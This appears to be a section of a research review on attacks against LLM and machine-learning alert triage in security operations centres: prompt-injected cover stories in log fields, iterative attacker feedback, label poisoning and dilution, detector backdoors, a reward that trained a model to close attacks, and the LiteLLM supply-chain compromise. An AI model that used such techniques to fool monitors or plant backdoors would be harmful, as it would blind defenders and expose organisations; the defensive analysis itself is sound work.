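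*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success rates. It tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 were adversarial. The attacks tried to hide activity, cause false alarms, extract information or take over the output, and they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Splitting the injected text across several log entries, to evade filters that check one entry at a time, worked 76.4% of the time. Combining input filtering, firmer instructions and output checks reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still got through. The rates aren't directly comparable with those in the Watchtower study because the attacks had different goals, but in both studies layered defences helped a lot without stopping every attack.

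### An attacker who tries again

Canale used newer models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 4, and first tried fixed instruction-like text. He ran the same simulated events with and without the text to see which verdicts it changed. When he put it in half of all writable fields, it reached Flash-Lite in 13 cases and Gemini 4 in seven, and neither model closed a case because of it. When he put it in every writable field of the attacks' own events, Flash-Lite closed one case because of it but kept three it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and judged the altered cases more harshly.

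The number of cases is small, and the background rate of verdict changes was about 10%. Still, the result fits the Watchtower study better than it first appears to, because Canale's fixed texts were mostly orders, the kind of text that GPT-4o mini resisted.

He then gave the attacker feedback. A second language model, playing the attacker, wrote a short text for the fields an intruder would control, checked whether the triage model had closed the case, and tried again if the case stayed open. Forty-six attack cases had at least one such field.

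| | Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without any added text | 19 | 4 |
| Remaining cases | 27 | 24 |
| Of these, closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| After four attempts | 37% | 17% |
| After eight attempts | 56% | Not tested |

Gemini 4 was tested on only 28 cases before the budget ran out, with four attempts per case, so the fair comparison is 37% against 17%. Flash-Lite mistakenly closed 19 of the 46 attacks without any interference from the attacker and about 15 more after the attacker made eight attempts, which left 12 open.

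Canale also tried a stricter rule that let the model close an alert only if it output a confidence of at least 0.9 and the alert's risk was below 0.9. This cut the attacker's success rate to 30% after eight attempts against Flash-Lite and to 8% after four against Gemini 4.

A real attacker rarely sees a verdict but may be able to guess it, for example from whether the SOC locks the stolen account. A lockout could end the attack, though. Probing also attracts attention, since more than 80% of the attempts led the models to call the case malicious. However, the first attempts needed no feedback and still worked in about a fifth of the remaining cases. An attacker can also rehearse on another model. Canale replayed 227 texts written against the Gemini models on a small model that he had fine-tuned with supervised and then reinforcement training. In the 34 cases that had such texts, the small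 model closed five attacks without added text and 11 when the attacker could pick the best text for each.

### Why a warning does not defeat a cover story

The texts that worked in Canale's test were cover stories that contained no instructions to the model. One gave a malicious program a path suggesting that engineers had approved a debugging session. Another made a command look like a routine health check, and a third gave a maintenance ticket as the reason for using emergency access.

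A model can perfectly follow Canale's instruction to treat every field as untrusted data and still accept an attacker's cover story as true, such as a false maintenance note, because the instruction only covers whether to obey the text. Maintenance notes are useful evidence when honest engineers write them, so a model that assesses alerts well will give them some weight.

Suppose half of the alerts that reach the model are real attacks. A note about approved maintenance appears in 40% of the harmless alerts and in 2% of the attacks. The probability that an alert with such a note is an attack is then

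0.02 / (0.02 + 0.40) ≈ 5%,

and closing it looks reasonable. Once attackers add the note every time, the probability becomes

1 / (1 + 0.40) ≈ 71%.

The note's wording and the model's instructions are the same in both cases. The difference is how often attackers write such notes, and a model can't learn that from a single alert. The SOC could tell the model to ignore all such notes, but it would then lose the honest ones, which are a good way to recognise false alarms.

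Removing suspicious text has a similar drawback. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecFid* that a model can avoid obeying injected text either by handling it as data or by suppressing it. Tests that check only for obedience score both as safe, although suppression loses content. In a SOC, the lost content may be the best evidence available, since legitimate visitors rarely put instructions to a language model in their browser text.

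### Marking where text came from

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) proposes separating the fields that a cloud provider generates from those that its clients supply. The pipeline would shorten the client-supplied text, neutralise special characters, mark where the text begins and ends, and tell the model that the text is data. The software that links events would never use the raw text. The prototype groups events only by provider-generated fields and doesn't include the other measures, so the paper has no results for the full defence.

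The closest test is in the Watchtower study, where tags and a warning cut false authority in labelling from 68% to 15% but left 75% of summaries corrupted under imitated structure. The tags named each field and marked all field contents as untrusted. They did not separate what the server had measured from what the visitor had typed, and that distinction might help more. In the accountant's case, it would show that the server checked the password and the visitor supplied the browser text, but it would not settle how much weight the model should give that text.

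### Asking for evidence

A SOC can also require the model to cite the events behind its verdict. Canale did this, and neither Gemini model cited an event that was missing from the alert. On real attacks, 56% to 68% of the cited events belonged to the attack, yet the models still closed many of those alerts. His small fine-tuned models cited the right events 99% of the time but made the same kind of mistake. Citations let someone check what the model relied on, but the model can still draw the wrong conclusion from a real event, for example by believing a cover story the event contains.

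A stronger rule is to require positive evidence that an alert is harmless before closing it. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five common ways of organising a language model's investigation. The best of them missed 40.4% of attack alerts. When searches for related activity found nothing, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts, as if finding nothing showed that the alert was harmless. Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that closes an alert only if it finds evidence of a harmless explanation or has searched thoroughly enough. A separate model challenges each proposed verdict, and another makes the final decision. This system missed 3.1% of attack alerts but sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs.

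The improvement is large, but the test was easier than it sounds, because two rules about web-server errors raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the 1,022 harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts, with no false alarms. The challenge stage can't explain the drop in missed attacks, because all 31 verdicts that the final model overturned were false alarms. The alerts came from recorded attacks, and Tsegai and colleagues warn that the system may decide wrongly when an adversary has influenced the evidence. It is still unknown whether the system would resist a convincing false explanation from an attacker.

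### Checking with a source the attacker cannot write

The most direct defence against a false claim in an alert is to check it against another source. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of language models in network and IT operations, recommends comparing different signals and taking independent measurements when somebody may have manipulated the telemetry. If an alert mentions a maintenance ticket, the pipeline can look it up and should check that it predates the activity, that somebody else opened it, and that it covers the machine in question. The phone call to the accountant was a check of this kind, because a thief with her password could not answer her phone.

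Checking a cover story against a second source works only if the attacker can't write to that source. A thief with a staff account may be able to open a ticket that matches his story. In Canale's tests, the triage model could see who was on call and which devices were in the inventory, but it couldn't look up tickets, so his results don't show how many cover stories such a check would catch.

Having several alerts about the same attack can also protect against this manipulation. In Canale's complete pipeline, tested on three simulated worlds, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model answered. The other 25 depended on the model's answer, and eight of these had at least one alert with a field the attacker could write to. The model closed one of the eight without any injected text when Canale scored it again, so the attacker targeted the other seven, with one cover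 story per attack and four rounds of feedback. To hide an attack, he had to get every alert about it closed, and he failed in all seven cases. In two of them, Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert, but another alert that he couldn't influence stayed open.

The pipeline produces the extra alerts because it spreads an attack's evidence over all the accounts and machines the attack touches. This is sound protection against an attacker who controls only some of the text, but it gives analysts more alerts to read about each attack. Seven cases are too few to establish how reliable the protection is, because an attacker with a true success rate of 35% would still fail all seven times in about one test out of twenty.

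### Cases in products and real attacks

Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes the same weakness in a commercial product, Google's assistant for managing cloud systems, which can explain log entries to its users. An attacker could send an organisation a request containing injected text, which the organisation's own logging would store. When somebody later asked the assistant about that log entry, it would process the text as part of its input. Hackread's *Google Patches “Gemini Trifecta” Vulnerabilities in Gemini AI Suite* identifies the browser text as one possible place for an attacker to put the injected text.

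Tenable, a security company, rated the flaw as medium severity and warned that an attacker might exploit the assistant's connections to other services or lead the user to a convincing phishing link. Google had fixed the flaw by the time SiliconANGLE (2025) reported it on 30 September. The researchers' demonstration used a general cloud assistant and did not involve closing alerts, but a thief's browser text would enter a SOC by the same route.

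Kerkhofs (2026, *Log poisoning in AI agents*) found a similar vulnerability in OpenClaw, an AI assistant that can act on a user's computer. The program copied text from incoming connections directly into its logs, so an attacker could insert nearly 15 kilobytes of text. The danger is greater for agents that execute commands. Shah (2026, *LogJack*) got several models to carry out commands planted in cloud logs.

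Criminals have also tried prompt injection on security tools. In March 2026, Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, responded to a series of software supply-chain attacks by a group known as UNC6780 or TeamPCP. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, an account of Mandiant's report, lists prompt injection against AI coding assistants and security scanners based on language models among the group's techniques. The article does not give a success rate or mention any SOC that closed an alert because of injected text.

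## Can analysts' labels teach the model to miss attacks?

An analyst's label can change the scores of every later alert of the same kind, whereas a false explanation in a log field can mislead the model about one alert. The label has this wider effect because the pipeline treats it as the right answer, even when the analyst was wrong.

### How Sophos's system uses labels

The security company Sophos monitors the networks of many customers and closes most of their alerts automatically, using a system described in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025). When a Sophos analyst thinks an alert deserves follow-up, she adds it to an investigation, which goes to the customer with suggested remedies. Any alert she leaves out gets the label "benign" immediately. AACT estimates the probability that an analyst would add a new alert to an investigation,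 and closes the alert if that probability is below a chosen threshold.

AACT bases its prediction mainly on what analysts did with similar alerts. It sorts alerts into about 4,000 categories, mostly by the detector and rule that raised them, and calculates the share of each category that analysts investigated over the past 1, 7 and 30 days, both for the customer concerned and for all customers together. If the accountant's company had 40 alerts about unfamiliar sign-ins in the past 30 days and analysts investigated two of them, the company's 30-day share is 5%. If analysts investigated 900 of 10,000 such alerts across all customers, the global share is 9%.

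AACT computes similar shares for the accounts, machines and addresses in an alert and keeps the highest, so one recently suspicious account can raise the score. It also uses the share of alerts that analysts labelled malicious, the time since the category last appeared, and a few simple facts such as the number of accounts and machines involved. Gradient-boosted trees turn these inputs into a probability, and the customer's own share for the category has the most influence.

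The model learns how much weight to give analysts' recent decisions, rather than anything about particular addresses, which may be malicious one day and harmless the next. Sophos therefore doesn't have to retrain it often. An ordinary classifier picks up a wrong label at its next training run, but AACT's counts of analysts' decisions are at most five minutes old, so a mistake can change scores within minutes.

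### What the error rate measures

In six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. It closed 1.36% of the alerts that analysts would have investigated (its false-negative rate). Analysts investigated 13.5% of all alerts in the six months of data that Turcotte and colleagues used to develop the model. If the share was similar in live use, AACT wrongly closed about 5,700 alerts, or fewer than one a week for each customer.

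Analysts don't normally see the alerts that AACT closes, so Sophos estimates the rate by sending them a sample of alerts that AACT would have closed. If an analyst investigates one, AACT's decision to close it counts as an error. The rate therefore measures AACT against analysts' decisions. If an analyst also dismisses an alert about a real attack, AACT's decision counts as correct.

Most of the wrong closures did limited harm, because the same event had raised other alerts that AACT passed on. In two cases no other alert got through, and Sophos learned of the incidents only when somebody reported them. Analysts' wrong labels caused both misses. There may have been more, since this count can't include an attack that both the analysts and the customer overlooked.

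### Learning from its own closures

A model trained on its own closures as labels will reinforce its own errors. Suppose a category produces 100 alerts a week, and analysts would investigate six of them if they saw them all. The model closes 50 alerts, including two of the six, and analysts investigate the other four. If the label store records the 50 closures as dismissals, the share of the category's alerts labelled as worth investigating falls from 6% to 4%. The next week's alerts then score lower, the model closes three of the six, and the share falls to 3%. This happens without any mistake by the analysts, and the label store contains no evidence of the model's mistakes.

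To avoid this, Sophos leaves AACT's closures out of its training data. This removed 728,834 of the 1,202,868 alerts in the development data. It breaks the loop but skews the sample, because the remaining alerts are only those that an earlier model passed to a person. In the example, analysts investigated four of the 50 alerts they saw, or 8%, although the true share is 6%. A model trained only on such alerts also cannot learn that a closure was wrong.

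If the model closed every alert in a category, analysts would make no new decisions about it. After 30 days its investigated share would be zero, because AACT uses zero when it has no recent decisions about a category. This makes an unknown category look like one that analysts always dismiss. Other features, such as the time since the category last appeared, can help tell the two apart. Turcotte and colleagues suggest that starting from a prior estimate would be more principled.

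The sample that Sophos sends to analysts is also a safeguard, because it produces new labels for alerts that nobody would otherwise see. The sample is stratified, with equal shares for each category, so common categories don't crowd out rare ones. Calculating an overall error rate from such a sample requires weighting each category by its real size, a step Turcotte and colleagues don't describe. A small sample will also seldom include rare misses.

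### Wrong labels without an attacker

Neither safeguard corrects a wrong label. Turcotte and colleagues say customers report most labelling mistakes, so the labels are usually right by the time Sophos trains a new model. Until then, the mistakes affect the live scores.

Customers are probably better at catching harmless alerts that an analyst wrongly investigates than attacks she wrongly dismisses. They hear about an investigation and can object to it, but they receive nothing when an alert is dismissed and have to discover the attack some other way. The errors left uncorrected would then mostly be wrong dismissals, which lead the model to close more alerts.

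Turcotte and colleagues propose giving more weight to experienced analysts, and to decisions that several analysts have made about the same category. Requiring decisions from several analysts would limit the damage from one careless person or one stolen password. It would help less if the whole team shared a mistaken habit.

### Dilution by harmless alerts

Correct labels can also cause the model to miss an attack. Suppose one customer had 200 alerts about unfamiliar sign-ins in the past 30 days and analysts investigated 10 of them, or 5%. For simplicity, suppose also that the SOC closes every alert in a category if the share investigated is below 3%. AACT uses this share as only one of several inputs, but Turcotte and colleagues tested a simple threshold on it as a baseline, and it performed reasonably well.

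An employee now signs in to his own account 300 times through a VPN, a service that makes his connection appear to come from other countries. Each sign-in raises an alert, which analysts correctly dismiss. The share falls to 10 in 500, or 2%. When a thief signs in with the accountant's password, the SOC closes the alert.

The employee doesn't even need 300 alerts. If analysts investigated k of n alerts and the threshold is t, the share falls below the threshold once the number of extra dismissals exceeds

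k/t − n = 10/0.03 − 200 ≈ 133.

After 134 dismissals, the SOC starts automatically closing alerts in that category. AACT counts only alerts that somebody has resolved, so analysts would have to work through those 134 first, which slows down a flood of alerts. Waiting can also be enough, because if the 10 investigations all came from one incident and nothing similar happens for 30 days, they drop out of the window and the share of alerts investigated falls to zero.

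Turcotte and colleagues consider the risk of evasion low. They argue that an attacker would have to keep imitating harmless activity until analysts mislabelled it, and that a sophisticated attacker would rather avoid the detectors altogether. The dilution example is a problem for the first part of that argument, because the analysts correctly dismiss the employee's sign-ins and those labels still lower the score of somebody else's sign-ins. More careful analysts wouldn't prevent this, and customers would have no wrong labels to report.

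Several things would make this attack harder in practice. The attacker can't see the shares or the threshold. AACT also uses the number of alerts in the category that day and the history of the accountant's own account, and Sophos removes duplicate alerts beforehand. An analyst might well ask why one employee keeps appearing in a new country. But Sophos already gets large spikes in alerts on some days, often because duplicates weren't removed or somebody misconfigured a rule, so a spike alone may not arouse suspicion. Such a fault could also dilute a category without any attacker.

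The claim of low risk is plausible for an outsider who has to guess how the queue works, but weaker for an insider who knows. Turcotte and colleagues do not report testing it. A SOC could reduce the problem by counting each account once per category, so the employee's 300 alerts would count as one.

### Labels from other customers

AACT's global shares allow one customer's alerts to change another customer's scores. This is useful for a new customer, for whom the system has no data, but an attacker could use it to affect a company's scores without touching its network. The attacker could generate harmless alerts at a poorly protected customer or become a customer.

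If analysts investigated 500 of 10,000 alerts across all customers, he would need 6,667 extra dismissals to bring the global share from 5% to below 3%, about fifty times as many as in the single-company example. The change would then apply to every customer. A large customer with a noisy scanner could also cause this change by accident.

In AACT, a customer's own history matters more than the global figures, which limits the damage. The protection is weakest for new customers and for categories a customer rarely sees, because the global share may be the main evidence in those cases. Microsoft's ranking system has a similar weakness.

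*BRFID* (2026) models a more direct attack on an intrusion detector that organisations train jointly without pooling their data. One of three participants flips labels so that its part of the model learns to treat attack traffic as benign. It contributes 100 decision trees, and the two honest participants contribute 200 between them. In a simple majority vote, the corrupted trees can't outvote the honest trees if those all agree, but the detector misses an attack if 51 honest trees also classify it as benign.

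### When a system assumes honest labels

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system for a large company's SOC in which labels change a language model's written instructions, so the model needs no retraining. For each type of alert, a language model reads 100 past alerts with the analysts' decisions and writes triage rules. It then revises the rules repeatedly to close more false alarms. Before using a version of the rules, the system checks that it would have escalated every past alert that analysts escalated. If no version passes, all the alerts go to people.

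Chen and colleagues tested the rules on 150 later alerts from each of four types. The system escalated every threat in three types and 80.7% of the threats in the fourth. The researchers acknowledge that a perfect result on past alerts doesn't guarantee one on future alerts.

They also assume that nobody has manipulated the alerts or the labels, and the safety check depends on this. If an analyst has dismissed an attack, the check doesn't require REFINE to escalate it, and the accuracy score rewards rules that close it. For one alert type, analysts had escalated only eight of the 100 past alerts. Changing one of those eight labels would remove an eighth of the examples that the check protects.

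People check a sample of REFINE's closures, and if they find a missed threat, the system writes new rules from the latest alerts and drops the older ones. This eventually removes a poisoned label, unless the attacker keeps adding more. As with AACT, the sample helps only if the people who check it recognise the attack.

### Experiments with poisoned labels

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) tested how wrong labels affect language models that sort alerts. The researchers created 1,000 artificial alerts about suspicious programs, then added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled "benign". They fine-tuned two small models with and without the added alerts. The table gives the results in per cent.

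| Training | Overall accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Overall accuracy, Qwen3 4B | Alice's malicious alerts called benign, Llama | Alice's malicious alerts called benign, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 18.0 | 17.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean labels | 96 | 86 | 20 | 71 |
| Poisoned labels | 82.7 | 82.7 | 100 | 100 |

Karlsen and Eilertsen's experiment doesn't show that the poisoned models ignored only Alice's attacks. The paper concludes that a poisoned model can look like a great improvement while ignoring every attack through one account. The models did ignore Alice's attacks, but they may have ignored other users' attacks too. The 17.3% for the original Qwen model and the 82.7% for the poisoned models add up to 100%, as would happen if the original model called every alert malicious and the poisoned ones called every alert benign. The paper gives no separate figure for other users' malicious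 alerts. A SOC would notice a model that dismisses everything much sooner than one that dismisses a single user's alerts.

In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) tested an intrusion detector that learns new kinds of attack in stages and retrains on a store of old examples so that it doesn't forget the earlier ones. Flipping labels in the store cut accuracy from 0.9995 to 0.0053 "at a 1% budget", which means that the store held 1% of the training data and the attack flipped every label in it. Accuracy without any store was 0.0052, so corrupting the whole store was about as bad as deleting it. We can learn little from this about the effect of a few wrong labels.

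Ariffin and colleagues also planted a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. They gave some of the stored examples an unusual timing pattern and the label "benign". Overall accuracy stayed above 0.97, but the detector classified 95% to 100% of attack traffic with that pattern as benign. An attacker could produce the pattern by timing their packets.

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted an effective backdoor in a similar detector by changing only 0.001% of the training data, or one record in 100,000. Performance on clean data hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the backdoor. To find such backdoors, they compare the suspect model with one trained on a small set of trusted records, and rank the features by how differently the two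 models respond to them. In three tests, the poisoned feature ranked first or second. The method works only if the SOC has some records it can trust.

These backdoors involve changed features as well as labels. Label errors spread across the data seem to do less harm. In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), flipping 5% or 10% of the 1,134 attack labels (56 or 113) did not make a small classifier miss any attack in the test set. At a higher rate, its behaviour changed abruptly.

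The number of wrong labels therefore matters less than where they are. In the dilution example, an insider who changed five of the 10 investigated alerts to dismissals would cut the category's share to 5 in 200, or 2.5%, which is below the threshold. Five wrong labels scattered over a million alerts would have no visible effect.

An attacker may be able to cause wrong labels without access to the label store. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) studies malware detectors that take their labels from antivirus products. Its attack creates files that these products mislabel, so that a detector trained on the labels will misjudge a chosen target. The attack succeeded when Microsoft Defender was the only source of labels. A SOC that copies another product's verdicts into its own label store could have the same problem.

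### A reward that favours closing

Even with correct labels, the training method can teach a model to close too much. Canale trained his small language model in two steps. Supervised training showed it the correct verdicts from the simulator. Reinforcement learning then had it try several answers to each alert and strengthened the ones that earned a higher reward. The main rewards were:

| Model's verdict | If the alert is an attack | If it is a false alarm |
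|---|---|---|
| Benign, which closes it | −1 | +1 |
| Send to an analyst for review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

Suppose the probability that an alert is an attack is p. Closing it earns +1 with probability 1 − p and −1 with probability p, so the expected reward is

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.

Sending it for review earns 0.5p on average. Closing therefore pays better when

1 − 2p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4.

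A model that maximised this reward would close an alert that had a 39% chance of being an attack. If p is the probability of an attack, the verdict "malicious" earns 1.5p − 0.5 on average, which is more than review earns when p is above 0.5. The model would therefore send an alert for review only when p is between 0.4 and 0.5, even though uncertain alerts are the ones that most need an analyst.

Canale withheld ten attack types from training and tested the model on 83 alerts about them. He ran the reinforcement learning six times, with some changes to the settings, and compared it with a second round of supervised training.

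| Training | Unseen attack types wrongly closed | Familiar attack types wrongly closed | False alarms closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervised round | 36% | 11% | 89% |
| One supervised round, then reinforcement learning | 43–86% | 14–34% | 94–99% |
| Two supervised rounds | 13% | 2% | 89% |

All six runs made the model close more attacks than before, while another round of supervised training made it close far fewer. Canale suggests that the model learned to close when the reward favoured closing, and that it gave the lowest probabilities of attack to types it had never seen. He calls this a hypothesis because he couldn't observe those probabilities. The model stated a confidence of 0.9 in every answer, which it had learned from its supervised training examples.

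He also tried making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger. By the same arithmetic, closing an alert should then be the better choice only when p is below about 0.15. With the larger penalty, the share of alerts about unseen attacks that the model closed fell from 57% to 43% in one pair of runs and rose from 68% to 70% in the other.

One reason is that the training method, called GRPO, rewards each answer relative to the other answers to the same alert. Suppose the model answers an attack alert four times, closing it twice and sending it for review twice. The rewards are −1, −1, 0.5 and 0.5. After GRPO subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, they become −1, −1, 1 and 1. A penalty of −5 instead of −1 would give the same result, so the larger penalty has no effect in such a group.

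The evidence for Canale's explanation is limited in other ways too. In each run, the model could learn from only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups of answers, because in most groups the rewards didn't differ. When he included all the attack types in training, a single run of reinforcement learning reduced wrongful closures from 26.9% to 15.6%. That model had started out closing more attacks than the one trained without the ten types. Canale thinks the reward may pull both models towards a similar closure rate, but says his runs don't establish this. He recommends testing any trained triage model on attack types left out of its training, and repeating the training several times.

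## Is the model in use the one that was approved?

Suppose the SOC has trained a classifier, tested it on attack types left out of training, and approved it. The pipeline can still give wrong scores if somebody changes a part around the model.

The thief who used the accountant's password signed in from an unfamiliar browser after two wrong attempts. Those two facts raised his score to 0.38, well above the closure threshold of 0.15. An update to the sign-in server could rename the two fields that record them. If the feature code, which turns records into the classifier's inputs, reads missing fields as zero, his score would then drop to 0.12 and the pipeline would close the alert, even though the model file is identical to the approved one.

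| Part | A change that could close the thief's alert |
|---|---|
| Model file | The weights for unfamiliar browsers and wrong passwords fall to zero |
| Feature code | The code stops reading those two fields |
| Prompt, for a language model | The warning about untrusted text disappears |
| Threshold | The closure limit rises from 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Suppression rules | A new exception hides sign-ins from hotel networks |
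| Libraries and gateways | A program between the SIEM and the model replaces the verdict |

An attacker could make any of these changes, but so could a colleague trying to fix something else. The SOC should approve the parts together as one version, because a threshold of 0.15 chosen for one model's scores may mean something different for another's.

### Checking the version at loading

A SOC that runs its own model can check the version in five steps:

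1. The team tests a candidate and computes a hash of each file, including the prompt and the settings.
2. It lists the hashes in a manifest, with the version number and the test results.
3. An approver signs the manifest with a private key. Who may do this is a question of authorisation.
4. A model registry, which is a catalogue of versions, stores the files, the manifest and the signature, and records which version the SOC has approved for live use.
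5. When the scoring server starts, it fetches that version, checks the signature with a public key it already holds, and recomputes the hashes. If anything differs, it doesn't load the model.

The hashes identify the model more reliably than the version's name does, because somebody with access to the registry could replace the files stored under the name "triage-7" but could not in practice make different files with the same hashes.

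A valid signature doesn't show that a version is current. If version 5 missed attacks that version 7 catches, an intruder who can edit the registry could point the server back to version 5, whose signature is still valid. The approval status therefore needs protection too. The server also checks the signature only when it loads the model, so if it reads its threshold from a database every minute, somebody can change the threshold an hour later without failing the check. An intruder who controls the server can also remove the check.

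A signature also cannot show whether the model was sound when the approver signed it. An approver who looked only at accuracy would sign a model with a backdoor like the one Spelter and colleagues planted, and every later check would confirm that the server was running that model.

### Why a gateway is a sensitive place

A SOC may reach hosted language models through a gateway, a program that offers one connection to many suppliers. The gateway adds the chosen supplier's access key to each request, forwards the request and returns the answer.

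Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* describes LiteLLM, a popular gateway, as sitting between developers and nearly every major hosted language model. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* names CrewAI, DSPy and Microsoft GraphRAG among the frameworks that use it. A SOC could therefore be running LiteLLM inside an AI agent without knowing.

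Whoever controls a SOC's gateway can read every alert that passes through it, change "malicious" to "benign" for chosen accounts, send requests to a weaker model, or copy the suppliers' keys. Mutual TLS between the SIEM and the gateway would not reveal any of this, because the SIEM is still connected to the genuine gateway. Signing the model would not help either, since none of these attacks alters the model file.

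### The LiteLLM compromise

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install libraries. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) describes code that collected keys for remote machines, cloud credentials, database settings and other secrets, then sent them to the attackers. The code also installed a background service called "System Telemetry Service", which contacted another server for instructions. OSV tells anyone who ran either version to assume that the attackers have every credential LiteLLM could access.

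The advisory names no SOC among the victims. It describes credential theft and does not mention altered model answers, though a program that fetches new instructions could have done more.

LiteLLM's build pipeline ran a security scanner called Trivy without specifying which version to use. In *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer say they think the pipeline therefore picked up a compromised version (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). Every step of the pipeline shared one environment, where the scanner could read long-lived credentials for publishing releases. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) adds that the attackers apparently uploaded the malicious versions straight to PyPI, bypassing the official release process. The source code stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

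Accounts of the scale differ. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the versions were exposed for 2 hours 32 minutes and downloaded more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, by the company whose employee reported the malware, counts 46,996 downloads in what the company believed was a 46-minute window. Help Net Security later gave figures of "nearly 47,000" downloads and three hours. PyPI's figures are probably the best, since its staff handled the quarantine and published a timeline afterwards.

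The number of downloads may exceed the number of victims, because an automated build may download the same library many times. According to FutureSearch, the malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component, whereas the code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started. A SOC using LiteLLM as its gateway would have triggered the malicious code in either version.

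The attackers' version 1.82.8 also had a bug that made it start copies of itself without end and crash the machine, which is how FutureSearch noticed it. Even so, PyPI did not receive the first report until 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. Without the bug, the theft might have gone on for much longer.

### Fixing the versions of libraries

PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version by default. A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version and hash of each library, so the installer rejects anything else. LiteLLM's official container image, which packages the program with its libraries, had fixed versions and was unaffected. But FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions.

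A lock file has the same weakness as a signed model, because one created while a malicious version is the newest will preserve the malware. PyPI therefore also recommends a cooldown, such as refusing any version less than three days old. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both LiteLLM versions. It would also delay urgent security fixes, so those need a separate route.

FutureSearch argues that PyPI's Trusted Publishers scheme would have prevented the attack. The scheme lets a project upload from a named build process with short-lived credentials, so there is no long-lived password to steal. This is probably overstated, because the compromised scanner ran in the same environment as the release process and might have stolen a short-lived credential and used it at once. Dholakia and Jaff planned to separate the scanning and release steps as well as replace the credentials, which deals with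 both problems.

LiteLLM has since begun signing its container images. If an attacker stole only the publishing credentials, a customer who checked the signature would notice the forgery. The customer needs the right public key to do this, and LiteLLM advises fetching it by the hash of a particular source-code revision, because a hash can't later point to something else.

### Updates by the supplier

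None of these checks work on a hosted model, because the SOC can't hash a file it doesn't hold. It can request a fixed version if the supplier offers one, but must trust the supplier to keep that version unchanged.

It can also test the model's behaviour by regularly sending the same set of old alerts and comparing the verdicts. Some verdicts will differ even if nothing has changed. Canale found that Gemini 4 does not always repeat its answers, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Suppose 10% of verdicts normally differ between runs. With 200 test alerts, the SOC should expect about 20 differences, with a standard deviation of

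√(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2,

if the alerts vary independently. Twenty-five differences would then be unremarkable, but 35 would strongly suggest that the supplier had changed something. The test can still miss a change that affects only kinds of alert absent from the set.

Commercial security products sometimes receive faulty updates. In April 2025, Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, began quarantining legitimate messages from Gmail accounts. BornCity's *Exchange Online* reports that Microsoft blamed a machine-learning model and fixed the problem by reverting to the previous version, about six days after users noticed it. This fix suggests that an update caused the fault. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* describes a similar error, in which an Exchange Online model mistook legitimate messages for spam because they resembled messages used in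 spam attacks.

AppRiver's *Users' outbound Exchange Online email messages may be incorrectly flagged as spam* (2024) reproduces a notice in which Microsoft attributed an earlier fault in outgoing mail to "a recent change to our model". Ordinary rules can fail in the same way. According to Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026), an updated rule for web addresses, meant to catch more sophisticated phishing, wrongly quarantined legitimate mail. That incident lasted from 5 to 12 February.

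All four faults blocked wanted mail, so people noticed them. If an update made a triage model close more alerts about real attacks, analysts would only see fewer alerts, and they might well welcome the change.

### When a fixed threshold changes its meaning

A threshold can go wrong even if every file stays the same, because the data change. Canale trained a gradient-boosted tree classifier on three months of Windows programs, then tested it on the next eleven months. He had set the threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless programs, but in two of the later months it flagged 0.35% and 0.62%. For a company that sees 10,000 new harmless programs a day, false alarms would rise from 10 a day to 35 or 62.

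This barely affected the AUC, or area under the curve, a common measure of classifiers. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious program scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. In Canale's test, the AUC never fell below 0.9986.

If M is the score of a random malicious program, H that of a random harmless one and t the threshold, then, ignoring ties,

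AUC = P(M > H), and false-positive rate = P(H > t).

The threshold doesn't appear in the first formula. Suppose every malicious program scores above 0.9, every harmless one scores below 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. If a change in the data raises a third of the harmless scores to 0.6, the pipeline flags a third of harmless programs. The AUC is still 1, because every malicious program still scores higher than every harmless one.

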